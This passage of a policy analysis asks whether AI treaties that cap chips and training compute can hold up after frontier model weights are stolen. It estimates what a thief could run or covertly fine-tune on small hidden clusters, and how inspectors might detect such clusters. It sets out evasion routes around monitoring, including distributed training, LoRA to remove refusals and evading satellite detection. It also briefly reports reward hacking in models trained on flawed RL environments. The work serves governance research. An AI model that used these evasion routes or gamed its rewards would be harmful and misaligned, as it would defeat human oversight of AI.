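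Several other works make parts of this argument. Barnett and colleagues say that measures aimed at training matter less once dangerous systems exist, and that the spread of models "could make control of models impossible". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that controls tied only to training computation will need constant adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do or produce. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another LessWrong post, predicts that checking a model's total training FLOP will not be enough to rule out covert development or use.

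Nobody seems to have published the full argument that an unnoticed theft, followed by use of the stolen model on a small hidden cluster, could defeat a treaty's purpose while its records stayed accurate. Barnett and colleagues come closest. They compare five plans for halting dangerous AI and judge that most need tight control over who can access the models. But they treat weight security as one of many requirements, rate it as needing significant work before anyone could rely on it, and do not ask how well a training limit would work if that security failed. The gap is probably due in part to a choice of scope. Scher and Thiergart explain that they concentrate on large pre-training runs because these are a common, if highly imperfect, proxy for danger and make the verification problem easier to divide up. They expect that the main risk will at times come from running existing models, and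 that effective governance will then be much harder.

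## What could a thief do with a stolen model and few chips?

A stolen model does no work until it runs on chips, which gives defenders of chip-based treaties a good reply to the argument from theft. What a country gets out of AI depends on how good its model is and on how many copies it can run at once. A theft brings the thief level on quality but adds nothing to the number of copies. The owner might run the model as millions of workers who never sleep, while the thief, with a handful of chips, runs a few dozen. To catch up, the thief needs more chips, and those are expensive, come from very few factories and count toward the treaty's limits. (A copy here means one session of the model working on one task. Many copies can share a single set of weights.)

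A thief with few chips would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI therefore had roughly 109,000 times the 16 chips that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave undeclared. The gap is probably wider now, since OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in each of the two previous years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A thief also can't count on finding idle chips cheaply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

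How much this restrains a thief depends on how many copies the intended use takes, and some uses take very few.

### Fitting the model into 16 chips

A computer has to hold a model's weights in its chips' own fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. The model in the reference case has a trillion weights, which take up 2,000 GB at two bytes each. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the thief would need 25 of them, more than the allowance of 16. Rounding each weight to one byte, usually with little loss of quality, cuts the total to 1,000 GB, which fits on 13 chips.

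Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and the thief needs the remaining 280 GB for the copies' working memory. During a task, a model stores a record of everything it has read and written, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. The cache grows as the task gets longer. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents on coding jobs in which the text can exceed a million tokens (words or pieces of words). More than 95 percent of what the agents read in the benchmark comes from the cache.

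The size of the record depends on the model's design. For a task of 100,000 tokens, it is about 7 GB in DeepSeek-V3 and about 52 GB in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, based on their published designs and two bytes per number. A thief with 16 H100s could therefore use the 280 GB to run between 5 and 40 copies at once on tasks of that length, and many more on short questions.

The allowance permits more inference than the chip count suggests, though, because the draft counts chips by computing speed, and inference is often limited by memory instead. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on China, has about 15 percent of an H100's speed but 96 GB of memory. Sixteen H100-equivalents could therefore be 107 H20s, with more than 10,000 GB of memory in total, ten times the size of the weights.

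*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) starts to measure this difference by comparing chips on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as speed. On that basis, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing speed grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of speed in a treaty register would therefore have supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start. A register that also recorded memory would reflect much of this increase.

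### From chips to copies

On larger clusters, speed usually limits the number of copies before memory does. In early 2025 DeepSeek published a day's statistics from the servers that ran its V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion parameters. On average it used about 1,800 H800s, which match the H100 in computing speed but have slower links. They generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, while also processing 608 billion input tokens. Each user received roughly 20 tokens a second. A trillion-parameter model of the same design would need about 50% more computation per token, so a chip would generate around 720 tokens a second. Each chip could therefore run about 35 copies at 20 tokens a second each.

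This estimate assumes conditions that favor the thief. DeepSeek's models use about 6 percent of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run them. Its users' texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, far shorter than an agent's. DeepSeek also spread each model across more than a hundred chips to reach this speed.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) supports a much lower figure. It estimates that the chips made from 2025 through 2027, running today's most capable models, could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so these totals imply 33 to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so a top model takes 11 to 57 times as much hardware per agent. If the stolen model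 needed that much more hardware than DeepSeek's, each chip could run between 0.6 and 3 copies instead of 35.

The table's low estimate is one copy per chip, and its high estimate is 35. The row for 16 chips uses the memory limit instead. In the staff numbers, each copy equals 4.2 full-time workers.

| H100s | Share of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | Copies at once | Full-time staff with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
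| 16 | 0.001% | 5 to 40 | 20 to 170 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1,000 to 35,000 | 4,200 to 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 10,000 to 350,000 | 42,000 to 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 6% | 100,000 to 3.5 million | 420,000 to 15 million |
| 1.74 million | 100% | 1.7 million to 61 million | 7.3 million to 260 million |

The estimates differ 35-fold because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computation their best models use per token. The shares of OpenAI's fleet are more certain, because the thief and OpenAI would be running the same model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, so it would run only about half as many copies as the last row shows.

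Counting hours also overstates how much work a stolen model could do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. However, agents work faster than people, which on its own would make hours understate the work.

The row for 10,000 chips probably matters more than the one for 16, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that clusters below roughly 10,000 chips cannot be reliably detected. With that many chips, a government willing to break the chip rules could perhaps run tens of thousands of copies of the model, and possibly hundreds of thousands. That is comparable to the staff of a large research institute or the workforce of a small city, but still well under one percent of what OpenAI could run.

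### What a few copies are enough for

Hacking is the clearest case, because an intruder needs only one way in. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack. AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that such gains are not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

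At these success rates, a thief would not need many copies. If each attempt takes one copy working alone, a thief with 16 H100s could make at least five attempts at once. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent at the later version's rate (1 − 0.4^5) and about 83 percent at the first version's. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a real company, unlike AISI's test network, has defenders who might notice one failed attempt and block the rest.

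Real products are harder targets than test networks. In Irregular's tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra also improved at the lower difficulty levels, solving 63 percent of Easy challenges and 30 percent of Medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a widely used product only once to threaten everyone who hasn't installed a fix. The model's owner could use its larger fleet of chips to look for the same flaws first, which is the best argument that chips matter even here. But the owner would have to find and fix every important flaw to keep the thief out.

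According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident after Claude Fable 5 came out. The polls are some evidence that capable models don't quickly lead to mass crime, at least when their developers can monitor how customers use them. They are weaker evidence of what a government would do with a stolen copy, because the developer couldn't monitor its use and the government would probably choose a few valuable targets that a household survey would miss.

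A treaty that caps training could also make a stolen hacking model more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so today a thief gains roughly half a year over anyone who waits for a comparable open-weight model. If the cap stopped open-weight models from improving, the thief's lead would last until the cap ended or someone else stole a model.

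Expert advice on weapons probably takes even less computing. At 20 tokens a second, one copy writes more than a million words a day, far more than a weapons team could read. A shortage of materials, equipment or skilled workers would hold the team back long before a shortage of advice did. This estimate is based on how little computing a conversation takes, not on measured results like those for hacking. The thief would also have to overcome any training that makes the model refuse such questions, which might take some further training.

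Other uses fall between these and the large ones, and their scale grows steadily with the number of copies. They include breaking into hundreds of organisations at once and sifting through the stolen documents afterwards. A thief with 16 chips would have to work through the targets a few at a time, while one with 1,000 chips could assign at least one copy to each of a thousand targets.

### What takes a large fleet

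The economic output a thief could get from a stolen model depends on how many chips they have. OpenAI served around a billion users at the end of 2025 with roughly half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,150 users per chip. At that rate, a thief offering a similar service could support about 18,000 people on 16 chips and would need about 87,000 chips for a country of 100 million. Most of these users ask a chatbot occasional questions, and agents that work all day need far more computing power. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, and matching their hours with agents would take between about 680,000 and 24 million H100s at the rates in the table. No hidden cluster comes close to that size, and a thief who sold the service openly would reveal the theft.

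Mass surveillance is a less obvious case. Suppose a government wanted the stolen model to read everything that 100 million people say and type, at 10,000 words each per day. That is about 1.3 trillion tokens a day, or 15 million a second. DeepSeek's statistics imply that one chip can read about 4,000 new tokens a second, or 2,700 for a trillion-parameter model. At the lower rate, the government would need about 5,600 H100s. It would need more than 60,000 if its model took as much computing power to run as today's top models.

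A government could instead have a small, freely available model do the first reading and pass only the suspicious one percent to the stolen model, which would then need between 56 and a few thousand chips. Surveillance would still need many chips, but most of them could run models that nobody had to steal. A cap on training or better security at the laboratories would therefore do little to prevent it. Limits on chip stocks might, but the government could use chips it had declared for inference unless inspectors also checked what the models were doing.

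Automated AI research takes many chips, both to run the copies of the model and to run their experiments. A thief with 10,000 chips would have about one percent of what OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2025. OpenAI's researchers also seem to want more and more of this help. Epoch AI found that their use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

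Having few chips therefore puts a thief at a large disadvantage when competing with the owner in business, research or sustained military effort, because the owner can always run many more copies of the same model. It matters much less when the thief needs to succeed only once. Chip scarcity therefore does little to help a treaty meant to keep dangerous hacking or weapons knowledge from spreading, even if nobody exceeds the 16-chip allowance.

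### How fast the restraint weakens

Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell about 13-fold a year, as reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Their full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives the same rate as a fall of 47 percent a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for four hundredths of a cent.

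Other estimates show costs falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that they fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. The rate may vary widely between uses, and neither study measured the cost of hacking or weapons advice.

The table shows how many chips a job that takes 10,000 H100s today would need at these rates, if the whole saving came from using fewer chips.

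| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2,000 | 400 | 80 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 13-fold | 770 | 59 | 5 |

If the number of chips needed fell 13-fold a year, the job would fit on 16 chips after two and a half years. At 5-fold a year, it would take four years. Assuming that this number falls as fast as the price is somewhat too pessimistic, because part of any fall in price comes from cheaper chips or thinner profits, neither of which reduces the number of H100-equivalents a job needs. But Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices have fallen six times as fast as computing prices, so cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall.

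These figures apply less directly to a thief, because they track the cheapest model at each date, which is usually a new one. GPT-5.6 Luna is a different model from o3. Someone who stole o3's weights in January 2025 would still have had o3 eighteen months later, with the same parameter count and memory requirements. To get the rest of the saving, a thief has to build a smaller model that performs as well as the stolen one, or wait for someone else to publish one.

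Price data can't show how fast the cost of running one fixed model falls. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that developers seldom lower the price of old models, so their prices wouldn't reflect a fall in cost. The same post finds that prices have dropped much more slowly among models with open licences than among all models. This slower trend still compares different models over time, but it is probably a better guide than the headline figure to what a thief could expect, because many companies can host an open model and compete on price.

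Better software for running models would help the thief immediately. For example, rounding the weights to half a byte each would shrink them from 1,000 GB to 500 GB. On 16 H100s, that would leave 780 GB for working memory, enough for 15 to 110 copies on long tasks, nearly three times as many as before, with some loss of quality. Such improvements often appear in free software, so a thief could use them without doing any research. They eventually run out, because the weights can shrink only so far before the model gets noticeably worse.

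A successor to the stolen model could save much more. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on two H100s, so 16 chips could hold eight copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took around 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about ten years. A thief with so few chips could not train such a model from scratch, but might start from a published one and train it on the stolen model's answers.

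A treaty could slow this process by banning research into better methods, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but the methods already in use would still be available. Without such a ban, the owner's costs would fall too. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that published models threaten the leading developers less than people assume because the leaders' own models also keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. Cheaper inference may therefore change little for a thief competing with the owner. But a thief who only needs to find one flaw or get one good answer gains from every fall in cost, whatever the owner does.

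The draft allows for the possibility that the parties might have to change its training thresholds after it takes effect. They would also have to change the chip allowance if better methods kept arriving. If those methods cut the computation needed for the same work 5-fold each year, the parties would have to lower the allowance from 16 chips to about three after one year to keep an undeclared cluster from doing more work. After two years the allowance would be less than a single H100, and the rule would apply to people who own one chip.

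## How far could a stolen model be improved in secret?

A stolen model does not improve unless the thief trains it further. It may already be good enough for hacking or weapons advice, but further training is a greater threat to a treaty against superintelligence. The thief starts with the expensive pre-training already done and has only post-training left, which has produced much of the progress in AI since 2024.

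### What post-training adds and what it costs

In the Cornell University lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists preference fine-tuning as a third method alongside fine-tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning. In preference fine-tuning, the model learns to give the kind of answer that people, or another model acting as judge, rate more highly. The reinforcement learning uses tasks that a program can mark, such as code that must pass a set of tests.

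OpenAI's models show how much post-training can add. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pre-training loss, the usual measure of how well a base model predicts text, leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. According to a Chinese account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than any of them but scored only 137.

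The computation used for post-training has grown quickly. DeepSeek made its R1 model by post-training V3, which had taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies that post-training took roughly 7 × 10^23, about a fifth as much as the original run. This figure is imprecise because R1's total is a rounded estimate. The coding company Cursor has since disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 took more computation than pre-training its base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Anthropic has given only an upper limit. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

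Researchers disagree about how much this spending improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. Epoch AI replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3.

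The quality of the base model seems to matter too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a chess experiment, chosen because a similar test on frontier models would cost too much. The experiment used models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on human games, and covered 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. A model's performance after pre-training helped predict its performance after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. If the same holds for large language models, someone with stolen frontier weights gets more out of each FLOP of post-training than a rival with the same chips and a weaker base model.

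### What the limit on post-training allows

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The table applies the draft's assumptions about chip speed to that limit and to larger jobs. The reference model is the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which took 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Size of the post-training run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
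|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit | 73 days | 3 hours |
| 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly DeepSeek-R1's | 1.4 years | 20 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the reference model's original run | 20 years | 12 days |

These times are optimistic for the thief because the draft assumes a speed equal to an H100's full 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* normally assumes 15 to 35 percent of that speed for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At those rates, 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning on 16 H100s would take 7 to 16 months, and the same amount of reinforcement learning would take one to four years. On 10,000 H100s, even the slowest case would take under two and a half days.

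Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to write its own training material. Training on one token takes about six operations for every weight the model uses. If the reference model uses 6 percent of its weights for each token, as DeepSeek's models do, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 280 billion tokens. At the most favourable speed estimated earlier, 720 tokens a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about 280 days just to write those tokens. On long agent tasks, where memory limits them to 40 copies at best, they would need about 11 years. The number of attempts the model can generate will therefore probably limit a thief who stays within the 16-chip allowance long before the FLOP limit does.

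The draft limits changes to older models because nobody could stop people from running the ones already published. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, which nobody can recall either. A thief also couldn't ask inspectors to approve a training run above 10^22 FLOP, since showing them the model would expose the theft.

A treaty that capped only pre-training would leave a large gap. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects laboratories under such a cap to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and that they might even slip ordinary text prediction into that stage. The draft's separate limit on post-training formally closes this gap, but Scher and colleagues warn that a major innovation in fine-tuning could endanger the agreement, perhaps with little notice.

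### Training across many small sites

A large training run on one undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would take years, so an evader might link many such clusters over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests this approach with a simulator. Rahman works at MIRI, so the paper partly checks the institute's own proposal.

In the methods Rahman models, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, often 19, so chips at different sites don't have to exchange results constantly. The sites then send each other compressed summaries of their changes and average them. Rahman assumes a 100-megabit internet connection, at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, and about two years of training.

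Working this way wastes computation. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging copies that have drifted apart, which can leave as little as 15 percent of the useful work. Small sites also can't hold large models, so the evader trains a small model for far longer than is efficient. The last column of the table allows for both losses by giving the computation that a single well-run data centre would need for a model of equal quality.

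| FLOP reached | Undeclared sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the draft's cap on new models | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The top row is much more certain than the bottom one. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's cap. The simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with no more than 16 sites, and Rahman extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many. Some assumptions, such as an ample supply of fresh training text, also favour the evader. Even so, Rahman concludes that a determined developer could afford the sums involved, and that someone with under $2 million of hardware could exceed the draft's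 cap on new models.

Rahman models pre-training because it is the hardest stage to spread out. A thief already has a pre-trained model and needs only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which require less communication, so the thief's job is easier than that of Rahman's evader. A modest improvement may not require a network at all. At the speed the simulator assumes, one site of 16 H100s performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, which is eight times the draft's limit on post-training and about what DeepSeek used for R1. A network of 34 sites would reach 10^25.

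Someone training a new model would need thousands of sites to reach a nominal 10^26 FLOP, and the result would be equivalent to only about a fifth of that compute. A thief already has a model with the full benefit of its original 10^26 FLOP. On cost alone, distributed training therefore helps a thief far more than it helps someone starting from scratch. The thief's one handicap is that the stolen model's size is fixed.

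### The memory limit

MIRI changed its draft in response to Rahman's work. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which MIRI published in April, a month before Rahman's paper, extends the definition of a covered cluster. It adds a limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to the existing limit on speed. This closes the loophole for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, and cuts the number of Nvidia H20 chips that an undeclared site can hold from 107 to 13.

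Rahman estimates that the amendment cuts the largest model an undeclared site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion, and that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Rahman also estimates that the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half. MIRI's earlier estimate, in its April announcement, was that the cost would nearly double.

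The memory limit constrains a thief differently from someone training a new model, who can choose one small enough to fit, with some loss of quality. The thief has to work with the reference model's trillion parameters. Training also takes much more memory than running a model, because the chips must store the planned change to every weight along with other working data. Rahman's figures imply about 14 GB for every billion parameters, so training the whole reference model would take about 14,000 GB. Two sites full of H20s could have held that under the old definition, but the thief would need 11 sites under the new one.

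Splitting one copy of a model across 11 sites is harder than giving each site its own copy. Each site would hold some of the model's layers and send its intermediate results to the next site over the internet at every step. Rahman cautiously estimates that with eight such stages, compressing those results would leave about 56 percent of the useful computation, before counting other losses.

One of the two ways around the problem is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the stolen weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The frozen weights take up 1,000 GB when rounded to one byte each, so one site might be enough. Developers often use this technique for modest changes, and it would probably stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. It is much less clear whether it could produce gains like those between GPT-4o and o3 on a model this large with so little spare memory.

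The thief could also distil the stolen model into one of 91 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps starting from a published model. This is easier for someone who holds the weights than for a customer who copies a model through its answers. The thief can see the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides from its customers, and the probability it gives every possible next token. No company can watch for suspicious use and cut off access. The smaller model would need less computing power to run and train, but would probably lose some of the original's ability, so distillation makes more sense for a thief who wants many copies than for one who wants to go beyond the frontier.

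### How fast training methods improve

Better methods would let a thief get more out of the same 10^23 FLOP. The usual estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), that estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues and covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

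*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that methods improve about sixfold a year. It places 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computation adds. It attributes any further gain at the frontier to better methods. The result depends heavily on which family is used, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

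MIRI's post estimates how quickly the computation needed to match a level that someone else has already reached falls, including gains from post-training. It estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold reduction a year for 2023 to 2025, and forecasts perhaps 20-fold over the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. The high figures may depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation, which makes followers look very fast by comparison.

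The table shows how long the reference model's level of ability would take to come within reach of smaller runs.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, someone could train a model as good as the stolen one from scratch, within the draft's cap, less than three years later. The thief's advantage would last if the draft's ban on research into better methods worked, but otherwise it would disappear within a few years.

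Recent evidence suggests that methods matter even more than these averages imply. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run. backslashN considers the low totals very bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computation.

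Smaller companies have made large gains too. The startup Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company matched the pre-training quality of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight base models, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The run took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as many as GPT-3 took in 2020. Sixteen H100s could do that in under four months at the draft's assumed speed, if the model fitted in their memory. Anyone with Magic's training method would have less reason to steal weights of that quality.

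### Do the methods leave with the weights?

Someone who copies a model's weights and the program that runs them learns how many layers the model has, how they connect and how much of the model each token uses. The stolen files don't contain the training data or the program that selected it, the settings of the training run, or the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of these reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心. The missing material would have to be stolen separately, which would be difficult because the knowledge is so scattered.

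Rediscovering the methods takes computing power. Epoch AI found that, at three AI companies, most spending on research computing went to things other than the final training runs of released models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that investment in computing contributes to progress in algorithms. A thief would save the cost of the final training run but would still have to pay the larger cost of the experiments needed to develop the next model.

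Small experiments can also mislead. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique saves a tenth of the computation at 10^20 FLOP and three quarters at 10^25. A thief with 16 H100s would need 20 years to run one test at 10^25 FLOP, so they would have to guess which techniques were worth using.

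Published research fills part of the gap, but Lambert says much is missing from the open literature on post-training, and that full post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for outsiders. The stolen model could help by writing training code and inventing tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But with only 5 to 40 copies working on long tasks, the thief would have the equivalent of a very small research group, and would have to test its ideas on the same 16 chips.

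A government with a capable AI industry is in a much stronger position to improve a stolen model. Its companies already know how to post-train large models and have their own data, training environments and engineers, so the weights may be all they lack. They would still have to adapt their tools to an unfamiliar design, which might take weeks or months.

Treaty rules on research would affect what a thief can learn from published work. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If a stolen model can be improved on a cluster too small to be monitored, publication would give the thief methods that the weights don't reveal. The MIRI draft's ban on research would deny the thief new public methods, though it can't take back those already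 published.

A thief who improvises may also produce a worse-behaved model. Anthropic has found that if even one reinforcement learning environment has flawed scoring, heavy training can amplify misbehaviour and teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing the task, 机器之心 reports. The company traces some of its recent incidents to faulty environments, though it has far more staff to check them than a small secret project would. If a treaty's main purpose is to keep people in control of AI, a clumsy attempt to improve a stolen model could be more dangerous than a skilled one.

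## Could a covert cluster running a stolen model be found?

A government that has stolen a model needs chips to run it. It can use a covert cluster, or it can load the model onto a declared cluster that inspectors already monitor and pretend the chips are doing something else. In the second case, inspectors would be looking for software rather than a building.

### Looking for hidden buildings

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten use this to estimate how small a cluster inspectors could find. The table shows the evidence inspectors would have at three cluster sizes if nobody had tried to hide the site.

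| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | View from above | Others with similar power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw this much or more, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus supermarkets and cold stores |
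| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

Cooling towers are a good clue to a covert cluster because they are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, so towers there would stand out. Towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and sites that draw less power use the same cooling equipment as their neighbours.

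The main evidence for a 10 MW limit comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single piece of open research. It shows that satellites can find sites of that size, but four misses are too few to prove that smaller ones can't be found. A more thorough search might find them, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

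A cluster can be larger and still go undetected if its operators deliberately conceal it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also say nobody has studied concealment enough to be confident about this range.

Other sensors help mainly when inspectors already suspect a particular site. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the exterior and need access to the country's airspace. Power records could reveal a building that looks ordinary but uses electricity at a constant rate day and night. However, inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and the records cover only grid power. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm an underground site, but only from nearby.

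Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to help find secret data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

### Following the chips

For that reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them, but chips companies bought before a treaty are harder to account for.

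Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

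Most of the other 4.5 million probably have ordinary owners. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI groups together without naming them. The remaining 3.4 million are in a category called "Other". Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are probably the most important owners in it, alongside government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

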